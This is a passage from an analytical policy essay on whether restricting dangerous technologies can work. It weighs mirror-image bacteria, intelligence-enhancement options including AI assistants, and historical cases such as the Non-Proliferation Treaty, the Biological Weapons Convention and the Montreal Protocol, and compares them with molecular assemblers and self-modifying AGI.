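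The participants did not endorse a treaty. They argued in their guidelines that even if a ban were 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01% would develop the technology, and that strict rules could put law-abiding countries at a disadvantage. These are serious objections to relying on a ban alone, but they are a poor reason to prefer voluntary guidelines, because anyone who would ignore a treaty would also ignore the guidelines.

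### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists already face a practical version of this question with mirror-image bacteria. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from one form of amino acid and its DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout, but nobody has made one.

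Adamala and colleagues asked scientists not to try to create mirror life in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024). The 38 signatories included the immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, the genome scientist Craig Venter and the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter. Kate Adamala had herself been working towards a mirror-image cell before she gave up the project.

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so Adamala and colleagues worry that a mirror-image bacterium might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also have trouble attacking it. If it could find enough food, it might spread widely and cause fatal infections in many species. Much of this is uncertain, since nobody can test the organism without making it. But the harm might be irreversible,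 and Adamala and colleagues found no benefit that would justify the risk.

They proposed that nobody create mirror-image bacteria or other mirror-image organisms unless strong new evidence shows that these would not be exceptionally dangerous. They wanted research with that goal forbidden and asked funders to state that they would not fund it. They supported continued research on individual mirror-image molecules, some of which could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. They also suggested considering controls on a few technologies that would make mirror-image organisms easier to create.

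Biologists can already design bacteria that depend on an artificial nutrient, but Adamala and colleagues did not accept this safeguard as a reason to make mirror-image bacteria. They argued that it might fail, and that once somebody had made a contained version, someone else could make one without the safeguard. They would therefore prevent anyone from making even a contained version, whereas the Foresight guidelines would allow a contained replicator and rely on its controls.

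Scientists discussed the proposal at several meetings in 2025. In February, participants at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering supported a statement against creating mirror-image life. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference on the risks in June. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror-image organisms. These recommendations are not laws, but the proposal is directed mainly at funders, whose refusal to pay for the work could matter a great deal while it remains expensive. Adamala and colleagues thought a mirror-image bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments.

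Mirror-image bacteria are easier to define than assemblers. Chemists can determine a molecule's handedness, and no natural organism is made entirely of mirror-image molecules, so a ban needs no exemption for existing life. Few people have a commercial reason to make the whole organism, whereas a nanofactory could be very profitable. Some commercial nanofactories might also be able to make the parts of a forbidden replicator, but a laboratory that makes a single mirror-image drug is still very far from making a living cell.

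The difficulty lies in the steps between making a mirror-image drug and making a mirror-image cell. In 2025, scientists debated whether to refrain from building a mirror-image ribosome, which could make mirror-image proteins more cheaply but would also bring a mirror-image organism closer. Ting Zhu, a biochemist whose laboratory makes large mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* that year that a distant threat from mirror-image organisms did not justify halting research on the molecules. Inspectors could easily tell a mirror-image ribosome from a mirror-image bacterium, but scientists and governments would still have to decide which of the two to forbid.

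## Whether intelligence-enhancing technologies are mild

Intelligence-enhancing technologies come first among those the policy would encourage, but intelligent people also invent the dangerous ones. Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, tried to persuade other physicists to keep their results secret. In 1939 he helped write the letter Albert Einstein signed urging the American government to take up the research that led to the atomic bomb.

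### Foresight against speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts that more intelligent people would speed up technology, including AI. He still favours enhancement because he expects it to help more with some problems than with others. People can solve many problems by trial and error, which takes more patience than intelligence, but controlling a superintelligence may allow only one attempt. If extra intelligence helps most with problems of that kind, it would help safety research more than AI development. Bostrom also thinks more capable people would be more likely to see the danger.

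His argument holds only if safety research depends more on insight than AI development does. That is plausible, since developers get quick feedback from every model they train. The argument also requires enough of the enhanced people to work on safety, but many might prefer a well-paid job building AI.

There is some evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate. In 2008 the economist Garett Jones combined the results of experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100-point rise in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. But the students had little at stake and did not have to worry that a rival was secretly building a weapon.

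Sotala and Yampolskiy's (2015) survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, gives the main objection to intelligence enhancement, which is that people who become better at solving problems also become better at developing dangerous technologies. Some philosophers would therefore combine intelligence enhancement with moral enhancement, the use of technology to give people better motives, but nobody has a reliable way to do that.

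The objection is strongest where a shortage of skill keeps people safe. Nobody knows how to build an assembler, so more brilliant chemists could bring one closer. The objection is weaker where money or equipment is the main limit.

In the earlier worked example, the effect of enhancement on risk depends on whether it speeds up dangerous or defensive research more. The danger arrived in year 20 and the defence in year 25, with a 4.9% chance of catastrophe in between. If enhancement made all research 25% faster, they would arrive in years 16 and 20, and the chance would fall to 3.9%. If it made defensive research 50% faster and dangerous research 25% faster, the chance would fall to 0.7%. If those two speedups were reversed, the chance would rise to 6.5%.

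### Embryo selection

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to get a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

If the score explains a share *v* of the variation in IQ, the average gain is roughly *L* × 15 × √(*v*/2). The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. *L* is how far the best embryo typically lies above the average one, in standard deviations: 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Dividing *v* by 2 accounts for siblings differing less genetically than strangers do.

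Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, modelled a gain of about 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. A gain that large requires a genetic score that explains half the variation in IQ, and no existing score comes close. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, used real genetic scores and estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points. Two other estimates for ten embryos, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* and *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, fall in between because they assume better scores than any that exist.

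| Estimate | Average gain in IQ | Score it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 11.5 points | A future score that explains about half of the variation |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 9 points at most | One that captures the whole effect of common variants, about a third of the variation |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* | 6 points at most | The best that current methods could produce |
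| Karavani and colleagues | 2.5 points | Scores available in 2019 |

Going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the gain by only about 60%. The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues tested the method on the heights of adult children in 28 large families. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five.

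Companies already sell embryo screening in some countries. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that one American company was telling prospective parents to expect a gain of more than six IQ points, which matches the upper limit of the more cautious recalculation. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, reports that fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care and that professional societies do not consider it ready.

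Even a reliable method would take a long time to matter. A child born in 2027 could not start a research career until the late 2040s. IVF accounts for less than 3% of American births, so if every IVF child gained 2.5 IQ points, the average for all children born that year would rise by less than a tenth of a point. Shulman and Bostrom expected significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and larger ones over several generations. Scientists might shorten the generations by making eggs and sperm from embryonic cells and selecting repeatedly in the laboratory. They have made working mouse eggs from stem cells, but not human ones.

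Embryo selection is mild because it does almost nothing to advance AI, assemblers or biological weapons. But it is far too weak and slow to produce the researchers whom Yudkowsky and Soares hope would solve the alignment problem. Removing lead from children's surroundings would do more to raise intelligence, and it requires no genetic research. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimated in 2023 that lead lowers the IQ of young children in low- and middle-income countries by almost six points on average.

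### Gene editing and brain implants

Gene editing changes DNA directly, so it could add variants that neither parent has. By 2026, the successful trials had all targeted disease. In the main trial of the first approved treatment to use the editing tool CRISPR, 29 of 31 patients with sickle cell disease went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editor that researchers had designed in about six months to correct his rare mutation.

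Each of these treatments makes a single kind of change, in blood or liver cells. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and researchers often cannot tell which variants cause a difference and which are merely located near ones that do. Brain cells are also much harder to reach. Editing an embryo would reach every cell, but each edit could cause unintended damage, and many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. If these problems were solved, the gain could be much larger than from selection, though the children would still need about twenty years to grow up. The research could also help people modify other organisms, including pathogens, but editing tools are already so widespread that one more use for them would add little danger.

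Brain implants could help adults, which would save those twenty years. So far they have mostly restored lost abilities. Neuralink's first volunteer, who is paralysed, began controlling a computer cursor by thought in 2024. The same year, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that an implant let a man with motor neurone disease speak through a computer with about 97% of the words correct, at roughly a fifth of normal speaking speed.

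The result closest to enhancement came in 2018, when researchers at Wake Forest University recorded activity in the memory centres of a few epilepsy patients' brains and played similar patterns back to them. The patients, who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, did about 35% better on memory tests. Many epilepsy patients have poor memories, so the result may not apply to healthy people.

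Bostrom doubts that healthy people would gain much from brain implants. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and a person can get most of the same benefits from a computer outside the skull. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, so a faster connection would not help unless the brain could also make sense of the information faster.

*The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (Cortese 2014) proposes that a self-improving AI raise human intelligence to its own level before each improvement to itself, so that no one mind gets far ahead. But the AI can change itself by editing a file, whereas people would need new technology in their brains each time, so a developer who skipped the human step would move much faster. The plan also depends on the self-modifying AI that the policy would restrict. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Kurzweil supports connecting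 brains to computers but expects this to keep people level with AGI for only a couple of extra decades.

### Whole brain emulation

To emulate a brain, researchers would scan it in fine detail and turn the scan into a computer model. With enough computing power, the emulation could think much faster than the original person, and its owners could copy it. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider emulation the most promising kind of enhancement. A team of emulated researchers might do decades of safety work in a few years, and if no competitor was close to catching up, the team would not have to sacrifice safety for speed. The team would also hold enormous power, so everyone else would have to trust them.

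The main objection is Bostrom's warning that partial knowledge of the brain might produce brain-like AGI first. He considers this the most dangerous route to AGI. Brain-like AGI would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align, and it would lack the compassion and other human values that an emulation of a decent person would have.

Bostrom also objects that AI designed from scratch would probably end up more powerful than emulations, so people would still face its dangerous arrival even if emulation came first. They would then have gone through two risky transitions, when they might otherwise have had only one.

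Eth (2017) replies in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that the transition to emulation would be much safer than the transition to other AI, and would make that later transition safer too. The brain tolerates small errors, and psychologists could screen emulations for antisocial traits. The emulations would also be hard to improve quickly, which would give people time to stop a dangerous one. If their makers chose careful and ethical people to copy, the emulations would be well suited to working out how to build other AI safely. Eth admits that economic competition might select for profitable workers instead.

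He would speed up emulation only if this made emulation more likely to arrive first without making brain-like AGI more likely to do so. A looser condition would allow some increase in brain-like AGI's chance of arriving first if emulation's chance rose enough. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if emulation comes first, 20% if AI designed from scratch does and 40% if brain-like AGI does. Research that makes emulation ten percentage points likelier to come first, at the expense of AI designed from scratch, cuts the total risk by one point. If the same research also makes brain-like AGI five points likelier to come first, again at the expense of AI designed from scratch, the risk rises by one point and the benefit is cancelled. On these figures, the research reduces risk only if emulation's chance rises by more than twice as much as brain-like AGI's.

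Eth argues that emulation probably needs tiny probes that can record activity inside living brains at the scale of individual connections, while brain-like AGI needs a general understanding of how the brain works. Funding the probes might therefore favour emulation, though they would also help research on brain-like AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that emulation research would necessarily speed up AGI very much.

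Developments since 2017 have weakened the arguments on both sides. The leading AI systems came mainly from AI research, and developers cannot read the systems' goals, so brain-like AGI may be little worse than the AI people are already building. That reduces the harm from a spillover. But emulation has also become less likely to come first. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes as the brain learns. Unless governments delay AGI for decades, emulation will probably arrive too late to help with AGI.

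### AI assistants

AI assistants already help hundreds of millions of people, and developers can improve them within months. They may help someone find information, check an argument, write software or plan an experiment. They are also dual-use, so tests of how much they help beginners in biology measure both benefit and danger.

#### Help in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' special filters for dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 could not use AI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human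 cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus commonly used in gene therapy.

In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and generally got further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62.

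The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect on the core tasks. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few participants succeeded, they had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Much of the difficulty was physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to handle cells. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI helped novices a great deal with biology tasks on a computer, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On long written answers about virology, people with AI scored slightly lower than those without it.

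These results suggest that AI supplied knowledge faster than practical skill in mid-2025. They are weak evidence about later, much more capable models or about people with laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because users may get better at using AI and developers may connect it to machines that do the physical laboratory work. The same limits apply to the benefits, since an assistant that barely helps novices make a virus may not help them much with vaccines.

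#### Persuasion

A thinking tool can also lead its user to a wrong conclusion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 written conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to either an AI or a person. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, had done paid research and could win cash prizes. Coaching against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters.

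In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more.

AI's advantage came largely from how much information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the debaters' speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and it made an average of about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were barely more likely to suspect an AI or a person of lying when more of what they had heard was inaccurate.

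An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that the training and prompting methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. A small open model with special training persuaded people about as well as one of OpenAI's much larger models, so limits on the biggest models would not remove the problem.

Five to ten months after the 2026 political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though it still exceeded that of human persuaders. The experimenters had also told the AI to persuade, and an assistant that tries to give balanced advice might leave people better informed. But a user who cannot tell an assistant's true claims from its false ones has to rely on whoever trained it. If a government or a large share of voters used the same assistant, its developer could influence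 what they all believed.

#### Forecasts and group decisions

Two studies give more direct evidence that AI can improve collective judgement. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people forecast real events. Those who could consult a capable AI assistant were roughly a quarter more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The researchers instructed one version of the assistant to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened, yet it helped about as much as the version that followed good forecasting practice. The trial used only six questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain, and it is unclear why the overconfident version helped.

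Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on political disagreements in a 2024 study in *Science*. Participants wrote their opinions, and the AI drafted a statement the group might accept, then revised it in response to their criticisms. People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. The experiments included more than 5,000 people in Britain.

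These tools fit the policy's needs better than a general rise in intelligence would. A government that forecasts better may notice a dangerous technology sooner, and rivals who can draft an agreement they all accept may find it easier to restrict one. But neither study tested people who had strong reasons to deceive each other. A mediation tool that can produce wording everyone accepts could also steer a group towards its developer's preferred answer, so users would need to inspect and compare tools from different suppliers.

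### Ranking the candidates

In each column of the table, 1 is the best rank. A benefit rank of 1 means the largest gain if the technology works, and a spillover rank of 1 means the least help to dangerous research.

| Candidate | Speed | Benefit | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 1: already in wide use | 2: large for knowledge and computer work, mixed for judgement | 5: the same models speed up AI research and can help with weapons |
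| Brain implants | 2: perhaps a decade or more for healthy adults | 5: no proven gain in healthy people | 2: recordings could inform brain-like AGI |
| Embryo selection | 3: over twenty years | 4: a few IQ points | 1: almost none |
| Gene editing | 4: over twenty years after a safe method exists | 3: possibly large, but untested | 3: better tools for altering other organisms |
| Whole brain emulation | 5: unknown, probably decades | 1: fast copies of capable researchers | 4: partial results could lead to brain-like AGI |

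These ranks are judgements, and the middle ones could easily change places. But AI assistants clearly pose the most important conflict, because they are the only candidate that can help soon and they also do the most to speed up the technology that the policy is mainly meant to restrict. Embryo selection is the mildest, but it may not produce its first researchers until after AGI is built.

Intelligence-enhancing technology therefore does not deserve priority as a category. The best candidates for encouragement are AI tools for forecasting, mediation and checking claims, especially those that developers can build on existing models. A treaty that stopped the training of more powerful models could still allow this work. Funding general-purpose assistants in the hope of making people wiser would be much riskier, because the money would also pay for more capable AI.

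## Whether past bans on technologies have held

Since 1945, governments and scientists have tried to hold back several dangerous technologies. Opponents of restriction often say that nobody can do this for long. The historical record gives some idea of how long such attempts last and why some last longer than others, which can't be worked out from the technological completion conjecture.

### The Baruch Plan

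In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to a United Nations commission on 14 June, in a speech that Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces. A new international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, such as making large amounts of bomb material. With a licence, countries could still run research reactors, make radioactive tracers and, to some extent, generate power.

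This arrangement would have made inspection simpler because any dangerous plant outside the authority's control would have been illegal, so inspectors would not have had to work out what a country's uranium plant was for. Baruch conceded that the line between dangerous and safe work was "not hard and fast" and wanted the authority to keep revising it. The authority would also have done its own research on explosives, to know enough to recognise cheating. Baruch based his plan on the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write and which also recommended an agency with work of its own over one that only policed others.

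Baruch wanted swift punishment that no country could veto, because he thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The Soviet Union proposed that the United States destroy its bombs first, within three months of a treaty taking effect, and insisted on keeping the veto. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively defeated it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

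*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet uranium, after which the United States could have withdrawn without revealing anything comparable. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed an intolerable risk to Stalin, who was already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials also saw little reason to compromise, because they expected their monopoly to last for years. The plan's failure shows how hard it can be to agree on a ban, but it is little evidence of whether the ban would have held.

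### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, but committed them to negotiate disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they could have nuclear power and research.

Reactors and bombs can use the same elements, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track the material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5%, and bombs typically use about 90%. Inspectors count and weigh fuel, seal containers, install cameras, and test dust for traces of more highly enriched uranium. They try to detect the loss of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is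 roughly what someone would need for a first bomb.

The line is imperfect, because a country that enriches uranium to 5% has done around 70% of the work of reaching 90%. Inspectors can also miss what a country does not declare. They visited Iraq's declared sites while it ran a secret weapons programme, and learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later obtained wider access, but only in countries that agreed to it. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

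Nuclear weapons have spread much less than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today: the original five; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; and North Korea. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries also had American protection or found the weapons too expensive.

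The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been less successful at disarmament. The nine nuclear-armed countries had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reports that members have not agreed on a final document at a review conference since 2010. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) reports that the May 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran. The treaty remains in force, but its members agree less than they used to about how to apply it.

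### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Work on vaccines and other protection stays legal, even if it uses deadly germs. The convention does not require routine inspections. A country that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

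The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its own programme at about the same time. The Biopreparat organisation employed tens of thousands of people under cover of civilian drug and vaccine research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn how big the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

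Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the United States was cheating too, and inspections might have shown that it wasn't. Countries began negotiating an inspection system in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

The convention may still have discouraged other countries, and no government now admits to having biological weapons. But a programme with tens of thousands of staff stayed secret for about 15 years, so without much greater powers, inspectors would have little hope of finding a small laboratory.

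### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Other genetic research continued. Nobody inspected laboratories, but few groups could do the work and most of them knew one another. As far as anyone knows, all of the groups complied.

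The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with precautions that depended on the danger of the experiment. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules that set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and still prohibited the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, including a strain that needed nutrients not found in the human gut. The Foresight guidelines later recommended a similar safeguard for assemblers.

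The NIH could enforce its rules on recombinant DNA by withdrawing grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without approval, and he lost federal grants the following year. Companies did not depend on those grants and followed the rules voluntarily. The NIH relaxed most of the rules within a few years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

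Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause briefly to work out safer methods, but weak evidence that a long ban would hold, because the participants expected to resume their work soon and no government saw the postponed experiments as essential to its security.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam when scientists found that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned this into an almost complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. People could keep using old equipment, and a few products, such as asthma inhalers, were exempt.

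Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report how much they produce and trade of the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Members restrict trade in these chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and a fund helps poorer countries pay to phase them out. Scientists can also check the reports by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they announced that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

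Countries have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. Substitutes made the phase-out much easier. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed early restrictions but later supported an international limit, partly because it could sell the replacements. Some of these replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to reduce them as well.

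The Montreal Protocol could also work despite some violations. Illegal CFC-11 did harm roughly in proportion to the amount released, so several years of cheating by some factories delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

### Human cloning and edited embryos

Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries soon banned the cloning of babies. A nonbinding UN declaration opposed human cloning in 2005. Some countries, including Britain, still let researchers clone embryos to obtain stem cells. The United States has no federal ban on cloning a baby.

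Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child in almost 30 years, partly because cloning is technically difficult. When Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 females to get two healthy babies. The ban on human cloning has also faced little pressure, because few people want a clone and nearly all prospective parents have better options.

The limit on edited babies failed sooner. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit said that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved questions of safety and society broadly agreed. Laboratory research on embryos could continue. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known about his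 plans, but the public found out only through his announcement and a journalist's discovery of his trial records.

The experiment had little medical justification, because doctors could already prevent the father, who had HIV, from passing it on. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice and none explicitly permitted it.

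No other case has come to light since the third child from He's experiment. In May 2025, three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year, an American start-up called Preventive announced it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. At the start of 2026, therefore, most of the profession supported the norm, but some investors might profit if it changed.

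### Comparing the cases

| Case | Could others see violations? | Was there a good substitute? | Incentive to defect | How long the limit held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Large plants, probably; hidden work, often not | For energy, yes; for military power, no | Very strong | It never took effect |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Usually, at declared sites | Nuclear power, and protection by allies | Strong for threatened countries | Over 50 years for most members; North Korea left |
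| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Rarely | Other weapons | Strong for the Soviet Union, weaker for most countries | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| Recombinant DNA pause (1974) | Mostly, in a small field | Safer versions of the experiments | Moderate | Seven months, until graded rules replaced it |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Yes, by measuring the air | Yes | Modest, and falling as substitutes improved | Over 35 years, with one large known breach |
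| Ban on cloning babies (from 1997) | Only if somebody talked or tested the child | Yes, for nearly all parents | Weak | Almost 30 years |
| Limit on edited babies (2015) | Only if somebody talked or tested the child | Embryo testing, for most inherited diseases | Moderate: fame, and later profit | Three years until the first known breach |

Seven cases are too few for statistics, but they suggest that the incentive to defect matters most. The ban on cloning babies has apparently held, even though violations would be hard to detect, because hardly anyone wants to violate it. North Korea tested nuclear bombs although the whole world could detect the tests.

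How easily violations can be seen matters more when the incentive to break a ban is strong, and it can change. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets still used open launch pads, so the two were distinguishable in satellite images. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit their missiles without inspections on the ground.

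### What the record leaves out

These cases are a biased sample because they are famous. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons that were never built are easily forgotten. He points out that most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered ended without a bomb. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more investigation.

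Such a list can also exaggerate restraint, since people abandon many technologies because they are expensive or useless. Maas includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as raising fears of an accident. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who considered petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. Secret violations can make bans look more successful than they are. In 1988, someone compiling a list of successful bans might well have included the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating.

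In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. By October 2023, the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. CFCs, nanotechnology and human genetic engineering were among the plausible cases the group had not yet investigated.

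According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering might provide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments. But the group doubts that any one country or company could have captured most of this value. Similarly, a vaccine company would not have earned an extra trillion dollars by ending the COVID-19 pandemic a month earlier. The group considers this the biggest reason to question whether its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

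Norms can also weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these collections because nobody has a complete list of the dangerous technologies that people did pursue. The collections do show that people sometimes don't build a useful technology as soon as they can. They are much weaker evidence that people will show restraint when a single company or government could keep most of the gains.

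### How assemblers and self-modifying AGI compare

For now, molecular assemblers have a lot in common with human cloning. Nobody can build one, the research would be expensive, and no industry depends on it. Maas thinks past restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way. Assemblers fit this description fairly well, although some steps towards them, such as better protein design, are profitable. Scientists and funders might therefore be able to agree not to build a free-roaming assembler, much as many biologists have agreed not to build mirror-image bacteria.

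If somebody published a workable design, assemblers would become more like biological weapons, because people could make them in small, ordinary-looking laboratories with equipment that might also have peaceful uses. Nanofactories could take over most of the legitimate work, much as new chemicals replaced CFCs, which would reduce the incentive to cheat. But Bostrom warned that a single breach could be fatal if the machine copies itself. Even if each of 190 countries independently had a 99.9% chance of keeping to a ban, the chance that at least one would break it would be about 17%.

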